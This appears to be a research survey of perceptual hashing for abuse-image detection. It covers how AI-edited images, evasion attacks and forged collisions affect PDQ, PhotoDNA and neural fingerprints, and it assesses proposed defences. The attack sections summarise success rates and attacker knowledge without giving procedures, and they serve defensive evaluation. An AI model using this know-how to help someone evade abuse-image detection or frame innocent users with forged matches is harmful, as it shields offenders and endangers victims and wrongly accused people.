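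A more serious problem is the theorem's assumption that the original influences the output only through its noisy version. The basic procedure meets this assumption, but *InstructPix2Pix* and *FLUX.1 Kontext* also give the network a noise-free copy, which could carry a watermark into the output. The theorem therefore does not apply to such editors, although both papers include *InstructPix2Pix* in their analysis. For these editors, the argument depends on the assumed shrinking.

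That assumption is also too broad. It covers any two inputs close to natural pictures, so it implies that an editor would also shrink the difference between two ordinary photographs, which a faithful editor can't do. The argument needs a version restricted to faint, unnatural patterns. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits don't account for the details of particular editors and watermarks, and that a watermark tied to visible features might partly survive.

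In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added a ring-shaped pattern to the low, middle or high frequencies of an image. They edited the image with and without the pattern, then averaged the differences between the two results across 1,000 images. The editing methods mostly erased patterns in the middle and high frequencies, while those in the low frequencies largely survived. Some kinds of blur had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not. An image-to-video model removed the patterns at all frequencies.

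### How far the theory applies to hashes

A perceptual hash summarises the visible picture, which is much stronger than a watermark. If the visible contrast is 25 times as strong as the watermark, the picture's power relative to the noise is 625 times as high as the watermark's at every noise level. The encoding and decoding errors that Batifol and colleagues measured are about three to six times as large as the 1% pixel changes of a 40-decibel watermark. Errors of that size suggest that a reconstruction could easily lose the watermark, though not necessarily. If the errors are mostly in fine texture, they largely average out when PDQ blurs and shrinks the picture. A faithful reconstruction may therefore destroy a watermark and leave the hash almost unchanged.

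The wave experiment supports the same conclusion, since PDQ keeps only slow waves. But it is weaker evidence for hashes than it first appears, because Lu, Zhou and colleagues compared two edited pictures with each other and didn't compare either with the original. An edit that turned day into night in both pictures could leave the added pattern intact in the difference between them, yet give both a very different hash from the original's.

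The reverse can happen too. *Robust-Wide* (2024) describes a watermark designed to survive instruction-based edits. In one edited picture, traces of the watermark remained as an outline of the character. If an edit kept the character and replaced everything else, this kind of watermark might survive while a perceptual hash changed completely. The watermark theory therefore can't predict how often hashes will miss edited pictures. Researchers have to measure that by editing pictures and comparing the fingerprints directly.

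### When the output is a new image

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to photographs and let a diffusion model remove it without any instruction, to study when the subject of a picture changes. With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At a certain noise level, the subject abruptly became something else, though parts of the old picture remained. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

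A test with a separate recognition network on 10,000 photographs confirmed this. Similarity in the network's final outputs, which represent the subject, dropped sharply, while similarity in its early layers, which respond to local features, declined smoothly. Two pictures can therefore share much of their local detail and still show different things. An editor that works from an instruction and a clean copy of the original may not produce the same abrupt change, so the experiment doesn't establish a general point at which a copy becomes a new picture.

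*Robust-Wide* treats the result of a very strong edit as "a form of re-creation" and accepts that its detector may fail on it. *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the separate task of finding the original from which a model made such a picture.

Tracing an edited image to its original would not settle how to treat it when using a hash list. If an edit removes everything that made a listed image illegal, the reviewer's judgement of the original no longer applies to the output. If an edit turns a harmless holiday photograph into an abusive image, even perfect tracing would find no entry, because the original was never on a list.

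## What do tests on AI-edited images show?

Neural fingerprints usually still match a partly edited picture to the right original, but the match score often falls below a threshold strict enough for a large list. There is much less evidence on the hashes that platforms use. The studies below include one result for PDQ and none for PhotoDNA. They run from edits that change 1% of a picture to outputs that keep only a person's face. They measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

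### Edits to part of a picture

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues includes a separate test of partial edits. The researchers took 500 of their registered product photographs and made copies in which one smooth-edged region differed from the original. The region covered 1%, 3%, 10% or 25% of the picture, and the software changed it in one of six ways:

- pasting in a piece of another photograph
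- duplicating a piece of the same photograph
- shifting the colours
- covering the region with a flat label and new text
- filling it by a classical inpainting method
- filling it with LaMa, a neural network for inpainting

Inpainting is the only generative edit of the six, because it removes a region and uses a model, LaMa, to synthesise content that fits the surroundings. LaMa dates from 2022 and takes no text instruction. After each edit, the software left the copy as it was, compressed it, shrank and compressed it, or cropped it. The design was balanced across the six edits and four follow-up treatments, so of the 6,000 edited images, LaMa edited about 1,000 and the software cropped about 1,500 after editing.

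SSCD ranked the right original first among the registry's 98,985 pictures for 97.9% of the edited images. DINOv2-S, the smaller of the two DINOv2 versions, did so for 93.4% and PDQ for 74.6%. The image code of ISCC, an open international standard for content identifiers, ranked the right original first for 50.2%.

PDQ's 74.6% score may reflect the cropping more than the edits. It would have scored 75% if it had failed on every cropped copy and succeeded on all the others. The split may not have been that clean, but PDQ did very badly on crops in the main benchmark, and changing a small region leaves most of an image's light and dark areas in place. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how generative edits alone affect PDQ. Detection for this mix of edits can't exceed 74.6%, though, because a detected copy must also pass the threshold.

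### Why the right original still fails the threshold

SSCD's results depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers set it so that about 1% of unrelated queries would match something in the registry, SSCD detected 99% of the copies with edits covering 1% of the picture, but only 33% of those with edits covering a quarter of it.

SSCD ranked the right original first for most of the quarter-size edits it missed. It ranked another picture first for only 126 of all the edited images, or 2.1%. Even if all 126 were among the roughly 1,500 quarter-size edits, the right original would have come first for about 92% of that group. Only 33% of the group passed the threshold, so for at least 58%, the right original ranked first but did not pass the threshold.

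After an edit to a quarter of the picture, the original is often still the closest entry, but it is no longer close enough to count as a match. Ranking and detection results differ for the same reason with ordinary alterations.

SSCD's score is also only a rough guide to how much two pictures share. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) describes a check on 100 still images, in which software copied patches between pictures to create pairs with full, 50%, 25% or no overlap. SSCD scores varied widely at 50% and 25%. If edited copies behave similarly, two copies that keep the same share of the original can fall on opposite sides of a match threshold. The check used patchworks rather than images from an editor, so it explains the spread in scores but doesn't predict a miss rate.

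The 33% covers all six kinds of edit, and LaMa's share of the misses could be smaller than average. The researchers had the most trouble locating the changed region after learned inpainting, because a good fill of a plain background changes few pixels. Such a fill should change a fingerprint less than a label pasted across the product, but an editor working from an instruction can fill the region with anything.

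Large edits probably do more damage to matching in these product photographs than they would in other images. Many of the photographs show an object on a white background, and the researchers placed each edited region where the picture had texture. A region covering a quarter of the frame could therefore cover half of the object, which contains nearly all the information used for matching. In a photograph with detail throughout, a region of the same size would remove less of that information.

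A large service could hardly accept false matches for 1% of unrelated uploads. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but detection of heavily edited copies would then fall below 33%.

### Locating the edit once the original is known

An organisation that keeps the original image can match an edited copy to it and also find which parts changed. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned each edited picture with its original and compared the two. The simplest comparison, a blurred difference between pixels, worked best at a fixed rate of false alarms. It reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means that the program marked every changed pixel and no others.

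That figure applies only if someone has already found the right original. When the researchers counted a picture as a failure if its original didn't rank first in the search, the score was 0.73 with SSCD, 0.69 with DINOv2-S and 0.53 with PDQ. The method could help a body that holds confirmed images separate a listed picture with a new background from one in which the abusive content itself has changed, but a platform with only the hashes can't use it. The researchers also compared PDQ codes tile by tile and got an F1 score of 0.04, because recompressing the file was enough to change the codes of small tiles.

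### Instruction-based edits and DINOv2 features

In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) tested a watermark detector on images edited by Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that follows written instructions. Their November paper does not measure image matching, but it is relevant because the detector relies on features from DINOv2.

Most watermarks add a signal to the picture. This one chooses which picture to release:

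1. The generator makes several candidate pictures from the same prompt.
2. An encoder, which the researchers trained further from DINOv2, turns each candidate into a list of numbers.
3. A set of random planes turns those numbers into a short code of bits, much as in NeuralHash.
4. A secret key assigns a score to every possible code, and the service tends to release the candidate with the highest score.

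The detector computes a picture's code and looks up its score. If the picture is close to one of the planes, the detector also tries the neighbouring codes. An edit that doesn't change the code therefore doesn't remove the watermark. Across 20 settings for ordinary alterations, the encoder's similarity scores almost perfectly predicted which alterations the watermark would survive, with rank correlations of 0.988 to 0.998. Whether the watermark survives is thus reasonable but indirect evidence of whether the features survive.

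The test used 80 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. A vision-language model wrote an editing instruction for each one, and Qwen-Image-Edit carried it out. The edits were of four kinds, with 20 of each: changing the colour or material of a minor object, removing a small background item, adding a cat in the background, and changing the camera's viewpoint. The researchers checked by eye that each edit was visible and left the main subject and scene intact.

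With 8-bit codes, the detector recognised 70% of the edited pictures, at a threshold that also wrongly recognised 20% of unmarked pictures. It still recognised 84.8% of the pictures it had recognised before editing. Some of these were chance matches, since the detector would still recognise about a fifth of pictures with scrambled codes. Allowing for that, roughly 81% kept a usable code.

The 12-bit version recognised more pictures before editing but lost more of them afterwards. Its results also show how much depends on the threshold:

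| False positives allowed | Recognised before editing | Recognised after editing | Share of recognised pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.8% | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| 5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 68.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 54.5% |

The bottom row corresponds to about 11 pictures before editing and 6 after, too few for a reliable rate. Editing did not make the detector flag unmarked pictures more often. At the 20% setting, the false-positive rate after editing was 19.2% for the 8-bit version and 20.5% for the 12-bit version.

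Three older watermarks that put their signal into the generator's starting noise recognised every picture before editing, but only 60%, 37.5% and 10% afterwards at the 20% setting. At the 1% setting, the best of them still recognised 17.5% of edited pictures, more than the 12-bit version, which had recognised few even before editing. The DINOv2 features therefore help more codes survive an edit, but they don't make the method better at detecting single pictures, and Yossef and colleagues recommend pooling several pictures from one source.

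Every version of the detector recognised pictures least well when the viewpoint had changed. The 8-bit version recognised 55% of those pictures, compared with 65% to 80% for the other kinds of edit. Each group had only 20 pictures, so the smallest of these gaps is two pictures, but one would expect lower recognition when the subject moves within the frame.

These results don't give a miss rate for hash matching, because the codes are far too short to identify a picture. There are only 256 possible 8-bit codes. If a list held ten million entries and the codes spread evenly, each upload would share its code with about 39,000 of them. A 12-bit code would cut that to about 2,400, which is still far too many. Adding bits makes a code more specific but also more fragile, as the drop from 84.8% to 74.6% illustrates. A matching system needs many more bits and has to allow some of them to differ.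 The study did not test such a system, and its pictures were AI-generated, not photographs.

### Testing whether one picture came from another

*EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of determining whether an editing model made the second of two pictures from the first, and if so, which model.

The method repeats the suspected edit. If a particular editor made picture B from picture A, running A through that editor again with a similar instruction should produce something like B, and running B through it should hardly change B because the edit is already there. The original instruction is unknown, so a captioning model describes both pictures and the program builds a substitute instruction from the two descriptions.

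Each candidate editor then processes both pictures. With five candidates, this makes ten new pictures, and the program compares each with B using six measures of similarity. The measures cover layout, subject matter and colour, and pHash is one of the two layout measures. A small neural network uses the resulting 60 numbers to classify B either as the output of a particular editor or as not derived from A.

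The researchers edited 50 photographs and 50 artworks with each of five editors (DiffEdit, FireFlow, StableFlow, Step1X-Edit and EditAR), which gave 500 true pairs of an original and its edited version. They added 400 false pairs, including photographs from the same category, artworks in a similar style and two frames of the same video. EditTrack correctly identified 489 of the true pairs and 396 of the false ones, an overall accuracy of 98.3%. One editor accounted for ten of the eleven missed edits.

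Simpler approaches did much worse. A vision-language model shown both pictures recognised only about one in ten true pairs. A second model, trained on the task, recognised nearly all of them but also accepted about 94% of the false pairs. A watermark placed in the original survived in about two thirds of the edited pictures and failed completely with one of the five editors.

The results depend on knowing which editors to try. The researchers also left one editor out of the training and added "unseen model" as a possible answer. The system still recognised 91% of that editor's pictures as edits, but it correctly rejected only 78% of the false pairs, down from 99%. New editors appear all the time, so this test is probably closer to what an investigator would face.

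Even at 99% accuracy, EditTrack could not be used to search a hash list. One error per hundred false pairs would produce about 100,000 false matches for each upload compared with ten million entries. The method also needs the original picture as well as its hash. It can't generate its edits in advance, because the editing instruction depends on both pictures, so a full search would take 100 million new edits per upload. It is better suited to use after a search, when an investigator already has one or two candidates.

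Abuse material raises a further difficulty because each comparison would require an AI editor to make ten new pictures from abusive ones, and many of the new pictures would themselves be abuse images.

The test also provides little evidence about whether pHash can match edited pictures to their originals. Jiang and colleagues used it to compare the edited image B with a fresh attempt at the same edit, but looking B up in a hash list would mean comparing it with the unedited original. The hashes of B and the original can differ greatly even when the repeated edit reproduces B perfectly.

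### Finding the original in a collection

Wang and colleagues defined a task called origin identification, in which a system searches a collection for the original image by comparing fingerprints. This is much closer to what a hash list does.

Wang and colleagues found that a network trained to give originals and their edited versions matching fingerprints fails when it is trained on images from one diffusion model and tested on images from another, because the models' outputs look different. A platform doesn't know which editor a user chose, so a fingerprint that works for only one editor is of little use.

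Wang and colleagues' own method takes the latent from a diffusion model's encoder and applies a single linear transformation, so each number in the fingerprint is a weighted sum of numbers in the latent. Training sets the weights so that an edited picture's fingerprint lies near its original's and away from those of other pictures. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear transformation can bring edited pictures close to their originals, and that one learned from a single diffusion model also works for others.

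The gain over ordinary similarity matching was large, at 31.6 points of mean average precision, even though the competing methods included some designed to generalise. If each query has one correct original, this measure scores the query 1 when the original ranks first, ½ when second, ⅓ when third, and so on, then averages the scores across queries. It therefore measures ranking, not how often the original would pass a strict threshold.

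Unlike EditTrack, this method could in principle run against a list, because the search needs only stored fingerprints. Someone would first have to compute those fingerprints from the original images.

### Generated pictures that copy training images

A generative model can also reproduce a picture from its training data, even when nobody gives it that picture as input. Researchers have used SSCD to look for such copies since *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, and their work is relevant to whether a fingerprint can match entirely synthetic pixels.

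A search can match a generated image to the picture it copies, at least when the copy is close. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) trained diffusion models on 300, 3,000 or about 30,000 pictures of faces and searched for the closest training picture to each output. The models trained on the two smaller sets plainly copied, and the search paired their outputs with the training pictures they reproduced, even though every pixel was newly generated.

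*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used a more realistic setting, generating pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 prompts written by real users. The researchers used SSCD to compare each picture with about 400 million training images. They found duplicates, including some whose prompts did not mention what the picture showed. But several of the high similarity scores came from pictures with a simple texture, which resemble many others. PDQ has the same difficulty with flat images.

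A search of that size would also need a stricter threshold than one that gives the October 2026 benchmark's false-match probability of one in ten million per comparison. At that rate, checking each generated picture against 400 million entries would produce about 40 false matches.

Later work often avoids deciding whether individual pictures are copies. *FPAN* (2025), which presents a way to reduce copying, measures each output's SSCD similarity to its nearest training picture and reports the 95th percentile. This is useful for comparing two generators, since most outputs aren't copies and an average would hide the few that are. It doesn't determine which pictures an operator should treat as matches.

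These studies can't provide a miss rate either. They use SSCD to find the copies, so they don't count any copy that SSCD fails to recognise. To measure misses, researchers need to know each copy's original without relying on SSCD, as they do when they make the edits themselves.

A generated picture can also look very like a famous image while reproducing almost none of its local content. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* compares generated pictures with well-known cultural images, using a network that rates resemblance from 0 to 5 and a separate measure of how much local content the pictures share. Among pictures with the top resemblance rating, the local content measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. If a hash list produced a match of this kind, a reviewer would need to decide whether the picture was a copy, an imitation or something else.

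### When only the face carries over

In the most extreme edits, a model restyles a portrait so heavily that the person's identity is the main thing left. *AIFR* (2026) presents a method for recovering a face-recognition fingerprint from portraits with makeup added by a diffusion model, or redrawn in an anime style. The method then compares the fingerprint with a gallery of known faces.

The correction applies only to the new picture, so an existing database could use this method without recomputing its fingerprints. But the test galleries are tiny compared with a hash list, with 152 people for the makeup test and 50 for anime. As with any face-recognition fingerprint, a match would also identify a person rather than a source picture.

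### What these tests leave out

The largest omission is PhotoDNA, which Kazempourradi and colleagues left out, along with NeuralHash, for licensing reasons. None of the other studies above tests either function on edited pictures. The only direct evidence on a widely used hash is therefore one ranking figure for PDQ, from a set in which about one in six edits was generative and about one in four copies was cropped.

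The edits are also a narrow sample. LaMa fills holes, and the 80 edits by Qwen-Image-Edit kept the subject and scene by design. The origin-identification work covers stronger changes but measures ranking. It would be useful to test PDQ and PhotoDNA, at the thresholds that services use, on ordinary photographs that several current editors have altered to different degrees. The test would also need edited versions of unrelated pictures. If an editor gives its outputs a common style or composition, they may resemble each other more than ordinary photographs do, which would raise the rate of false matches.

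Researchers can run such a test without illegal material by putting harmless photographs on their own list, editing them and counting the misses, as in the October 2026 benchmark, which used product pictures. The PhotoDNA licence makes such testing harder but doesn't rule it out, since Steinebach tested the function on harmless photographs.

Tests on harmless photographs can't establish how well a real hash list performs, because both misses and false matches depend on what the pictures look like. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found much higher collision rates among faces than among other pictures. Abuse images may share backgrounds, poses or image quality in ways that product shots and holiday photographs do not. None of the studies above used a deployed hash list or confirmed abuse images.

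An outside researcher who wanted to measure how often hashing misses AI-edited abuse images would first face legal barriers. The test requires the original pictures, because a researcher can't make an edited picture from a hash. In many countries possessing those pictures is a crime, and a research purpose may be no defence. Each edit could also produce a new abuse image, and making it could be a separate offence. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked to test on real material without editing it, and still could not.

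A researcher who had only the list of hashes and permission to query it could measure a real list's false-match rate, but not its miss rate. They could run millions of harmless pictures, edited and unedited, against the list and count how many matched. Measuring the miss rate would require knowing which pictures should have matched, and nobody can tell that from the hashes.

The work would raise ethical objections even where the law permitted it. The people in the pictures have not agreed to be test material, and every edit would add another abusive image of them. Someone would also have to look at each edited picture to confirm that it still counted as a copy, and hash lists exist partly to spare people from viewing such images.

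StopNCII's operator could not run this test even with full legal authority, because pictures never leave the user's device and the operator has no originals to edit. It can only use harmless substitutes, unless users volunteer their own pictures.

Organisations that lawfully hold confirmed images, such as some police forces and child protection bodies, are better placed to run the test. One of them could do so on closed premises and release only the totals. It would still need to choose carefully what to publish, because a table of misses by type of edit would be useful to offenders. An overall miss rate for each hash function, with its threshold and false-match rate, would reveal much less and would still help platforms decide whether to replace the function.

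## Can someone deliberately cause a missed match or a false match?

By 2023, research groups had shown in laboratory tests that deliberate changes to a picture could cause both missed and false matches in the main hash functions, as Kazempourradi and colleagues summarise. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for a working service, mainly because they assume different attackers. Some assume the attacker has the whole algorithm, while others assume he can only submit pictures and see the results.

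### Whom each attack harms

An evasion attack changes a listed image so that the system misses it. The image then keeps circulating, which harms the person in it, and investigators may lose a lead.

A collision attack alters an unrelated image so that the system matches it to a listed one. Whoever uploads the image, perhaps without knowing it was altered, could lose their account or be investigated by the police. Large numbers of forged matches would also force reviewers to work through harmless images while real matches waited.

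Causing a missed match (evasion) is easier than causing a false match (a collision). For evasion, the attacker only has to move the picture's code past the match threshold, in any direction. For a collision, the attacker has to move the code close to one particular entry on the list, which requires having that entry or the listed image itself.

How close a forged image's code must be to the target code depends on the service's matching threshold. A forger has only one code to aim for if the service requires identical codes, but about 83 million if it accepts 64-bit codes that differ by up to 6 bits. In 2026 tests on 500 photographs, forgeries against the 64-bit version of pHash succeeded in 42.2% of cases under exact matching and in 99.4% when codes could differ in a tenth of their bits. Because services use thresholds, success rates for exact collisions understate the risk to innocent users.

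### What the attacker can see

A "white-box" attacker knows the whole algorithm, including the weights of any neural network. Anyone can be a white-box attacker against PDQ, because Meta has published its code. A "black-box" attacker sees only outputs, which may be complete hashes or just match decisions. An attacker with no access to the target system has to test altered pictures on a substitute system and hope they also work on the real one.

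An ordinary user of a platform learns at most whether an upload went through. Each trial with a known abuse image is also a crime that the platform may report, a risk that attackers in a laboratory don't face.

The October 2026 benchmark included security tests on 100 registered product photographs per setting. An attacker with full knowledge could make SSCD, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the 2021 challenge winner miss every photograph. PDQ missed 97% of them, but only when the attacker could make somewhat larger changes. In the tests on 500 photographs, an attacker who knew the algorithm or had a close substitute for it could make all six hash configurations tested, including PDQ and NeuralHash, miss every photograph.

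A poor stand-in is much less useful to an attacker. Kazempourradi and colleagues also used a group of neural networks that included DINOv2 and SSCD to build altered pictures. These pictures evaded both of those networks, but only 10% evaded the challenge winner and none evaded PDQ. This suggests that a service has some protection if its function is unusual and secret. PDQ doesn't have that protection, since anyone can build a close stand-in from its published code.

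### The best copy detectors are the easiest to forge

To test false matches, the researchers altered unregistered photographs to try to make each one match a chosen picture in the registry. An attempt succeeded only if the chosen picture became the closest of all 98,985 entries and passed the threshold. With the same limit on changes for all four networks, the attack succeeded every time against the challenge winner, 97% of the time against SSCD, 36% against the smaller DINOv2, and 5% against OpenCLIP. Against PDQ, it succeeded only 6% of the time, even with larger changes.

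This is nearly the same order as for detecting ordinary altered copies, where the challenge winner and SSCD came first. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the link to how smoothly a good copy detector's similarity score changes as the pixels change. This smoothness means the detector can still recognise a picture after many ordinary alterations, but it also lets a forger move one picture's fingerprint gradually towards another's.

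The 99.4% for pHash, one of the simplest functions, seems to contradict this, but that version of pHash has a quarter of PDQ's bits, and the code only had to fall within a fairly generous distance of the target. The benchmark required first place in a large registry and a much stricter threshold. PDQ was also harder to forge than the 64-bit pHash in the test on 500 photographs. The benchmark's result is therefore good evidence about PDQ, but weaker evidence about simple hashes in general.

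This complicates the case for replacing PDQ with a neural fingerprint in a hash list. The neural fingerprint would recognise many more cropped and rotated copies, but an attacker who had the network could forge matches far more easily. A long list needs a stricter threshold, which would help somewhat. The benchmark measured forgery at a threshold with a false-match probability of one in a million per comparison, so its success rates are upper limits for any stricter threshold.

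### The dispute over realistic attackers

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably robust and calling some earlier criticism unjustified. Their attacker could see only hashes, had a limited number of queries for each picture, and could not distort the picture beyond a set amount. They argue that without such limits an evasion attack may always succeed, so its success would reveal little about the hash function.

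In tests on 100 photographs, no attempt to force a false match succeeded against PDQ, NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. The most effective evasion attack succeeded for 1% of photographs against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA figure fell to 27% only after the researchers added their own defence. The results support a general finding of robustness for PDQ and for forced false matches, but not for evasion of PhotoDNA.

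Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker knows. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on eight neural hash functions. On average, an attacker with full knowledge caused a miss for 98.6% of pictures, and one without access to the network's internals did so for 20.6%. For NeuralHash alone, the rates were 100% and 35.2%. The second rate is not far from Madden and colleagues' 28%, but the two groups used different limits and thresholds, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

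Madden and colleagues' 1% figure for PDQ also depends on how they defined a miss. They counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the hash bits changed (77 of PDQ's 256), because most pairs of different pictures are at least that far apart. A service using the 30-bit threshold that PDQ's makers suggest would miss a copy that differed by 50 bits, but Madden and colleagues would have recorded that as a failed attack. Their figure could therefore be much too low for such a service.

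The rule for false matches is closer to practice. A forgery's hash had to differ from the target's in at most 10% of bits, or about 25 bits for PDQ. Zero successes in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and a determined forger can try many pictures.

The limit on queries is the hardest to defend. Madden and colleagues say that the available programs were slow, which restricted how many pictures and queries they could process. But an attacker with his own copy of the function can leave a computer running for as long as he likes. A platform can limit how often a user uploads, but it can't control a program on someone else's machine. The constraints are therefore realistic for an attacker who can reach the function only through a service that limits his queries, but not for one attacking PDQ.

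### Training a hash with a guarantee

A common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while they train it and teach it to give the attacked pictures the same fingerprints as the originals. Training against some attacks does not guarantee resistance to others. *DINOHash*, from 2025, presents a hash built on DINOv2 and trained this way, and describes it as resistant to attack, but Sun and colleagues' attacker with full knowledge evaded it every time.

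Certified training aims for a proof that covers every attack within a limit. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, present the first perceptual hash designed for this. They train a network to reproduce the codes of PhotoDNA or PDQ, and then try to prove for each test picture *x* that

*d*(*H*(*x*), *H*(*x* + *δ*)) ≤ *t* for every change *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *H*, *d* and *t* are the hash function, distance and match threshold as before, and *ε* is the largest change the proof covers. If the statement holds, no change within *ε* can cause a miss, including changes nobody has thought of.

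A program can't try every possible *δ*, so it follows ranges of values through the network. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has one number in each layer and an input between −1 and 2. The first layer doubles the input, giving a range of −2 to 4. The next step replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 0 to 4. Two more layers multiply by 3 and by 4, so the output must lie between 0 and 48. For a real network, the program checks whether the whole range of possible codes stays within the match threshold.

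The calculation is cautious, and the range often includes outputs that can't actually occur. After ordinary adversarial training, Yang and colleagues could prove only 0.01% of photographs safe at their widest limit. That doesn't mean that attacks would succeed on all the others. CertPHash's training therefore also keeps the ranges narrow. It minimises

*L* = *L*(evasion) + *λ* · *L*(collision) + *μ* · *L*(stability),

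where the first term penalises the largest distance that a permitted change could open between a picture's code and its correct code. The second penalises different pictures whose codes could come within the match threshold, and the third stops the ranges from growing out of control early in training. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the balance. With this training, the proof covered all 10,000 test photographs at the same limit.

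### What the guarantee covers and costs

The guarantee against misses applies to small changes in pixel values, on pictures that Yang and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. It doesn't cover cropping or rotation. They tested ordinary alterations separately, scoring how well each system told copies from unrelated pictures. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ.

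The guarantee against false matches is much narrower. To obtain it, the program works backwards from a code to a region containing the pictures that could produce a similar code, and checks that the regions for different pictures don't overlap. This took too much computing for photographs, so Yang and colleagues did it only for handwritten digits, with a small network and a restricted range of pixel values. They certified about 95% of cases.

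For photographs, the only available test was to run attacks and count the successes. Attempts to forge a match succeeded in 18.7% of cases against the most strongly trained network, down from 89.8% against a network without robust training. In a test closer to content moderation, the attacks altered celebrity portraits to match sexually explicit pictures. Almost none succeeded under moderate limits on the alterations, but 21.3% did under the loosest limit, even against the most strongly trained network. An innocent user whose picture was falsely matched would still depend on a person checking the match.

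Training took about six hours on one graphics processor, five times as long as ordinary training. Computing and comparing hashes afterwards takes no more computation than with an ordinary network of the same size. The proof compares two codes from the same network, so it doesn't apply to a comparison with a PhotoDNA code already on a hash list. The list's original images would have to be hashed again, which would take more work than training the network.

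Jiang, Sun and colleagues later found a more basic problem with the version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ. In *RD-PHash*, they measured how fully each function uses its bits. A bit separates pictures best when it is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. On a scale where 1 is full use, PDQ's bits averaged 1.00, while those of two CertPHash versions averaged 0.50 and 0.43. At an average of 0.50, the codes of unrelated pictures differ by at most 64 bits on average, compared with 128 for PDQ. Yang and colleagues used a match threshold of 90 bits for PDQ. With CertPHash, a typical pair of unrelated pictures would match at that threshold.

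Sun and colleagues found this failure when they retested the PDQ version. It matched 100% of unrelated pairs, so its guarantee against misses is of little use. The version that imitates PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of them, which would also be too many for use with a long list. This kind of failure can't be detected from Yang and colleagues' score of 0.98, because the score summarises performance over all possible thresholds and a service has to choose one.

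### Adding randomness

Madden and colleagues propose a defence that inverts a random tenth of the hash's bits each time it is computed. This makes it hard for an attacker who sees only the outputs to tell how a small change to the picture affects the hash. Against the most effective attack on each function, the defence cut the evasion rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash.

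The noise also affects ordinary comparisons. Changing a tenth of PDQ's bits would put an exact copy about 26 bits away from the original, which is most of a 30-bit threshold. A service could avoid this by comparing the true hashes internally and adding noise only to the hashes outsiders can see. Neither arrangement would stop an attacker who runs their own copy of PDQ without the noise.

RD-PHash uses randomness once, when engineers design the function. In PDQ, a few of the wave weights are far from the median that decides their bits, but most are close to it, so a small change can flip their bits. RD-PHash first mixes all the weights using a fixed random matrix that preserves their total strength. This spreads the strength more evenly, so fewer weights are close to the cutoff that decides their bits.

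The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no training. With it, attacks could flip up to 71% fewer bits, even when the attacker knew the matrix. On 1,000 photographs, the new codes used their bits fully and handled ordinary alterations about as well as PDQ's or better. Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested only evasion, though, and their slides list a formal guarantee as future work.

DualShield, the method in *Double Down on Defense*, adds randomness to the comparison itself and has two parts:

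1. Before someone publishes a picture, a program alters it slightly so that later copies match it more securely.
2. When an upload arrives, the service adds random noise to both the upload and the stored picture, hashes and compares them, and repeats this many times. The majority decides.

The average results across the eight functions were:

| Matching method | Misses caused with full knowledge | Misses caused without access to the internals |
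|---|---|---|
| Original function | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparisons | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Noisy comparisons and altered originals | 11.8% | 1.3% |

These averages include the PDQ version of CertPHash, which had no misses under DualShield but also matched every unrelated pair, so its zero miss rate means little. Excluding it raises the average from 11.8% to 13.5%. The miss rate also varied greatly between functions and was still 43.7% for one of them.

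The repeated comparisons provide a guarantee as well. If at least a share *p* of them would match, no change to the upload smaller than

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can overturn the decision. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *p* at one half, *R* is zero, and with *p* at 99% it is about 2.3 times *σ*. The service has to estimate *p* from a limited number of comparisons, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

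DualShield would be difficult to use with abuse images. Much of its improvement comes from altering a picture before publication, which is impossible if the picture is already circulating. For some functions, the alteration also visibly changed the picture's texture. The noisy comparisons need the stored picture, but a platform has only its hash. The organisation that holds the original could hash many noisy versions in advance, but this would make the list many times longer. SSCD also missed far more ordinary altered copies with DualShield (23.6%) than without it (0.5%).

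Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a secret key, which seems a simpler form of randomness. Their code divides DINOv2's numbers with a set of secret random planes. An attacker with full knowledge evaded it every time, and so did pictures made using the stand-in networks. An attacker who can move the underlying numbers far enough doesn't need to know where the planes are. The key was more useful against attempts to reconstruct a picture from its code, which are a separate threat.

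### Secrecy and human review

Microsoft makes PhotoDNA's users sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Madden and colleagues. This secrecy keeps outsiders from using the full-knowledge attack, the most effective kind. But an attacker who saw only hashes achieved the 92% evasion rate against PhotoDNA. The false matches that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found among photographs of faces also required no knowledge of how PhotoDNA or NeuralHash works. Controlling who can run the function and see its hashes therefore matters at least as much as keeping its design secret.

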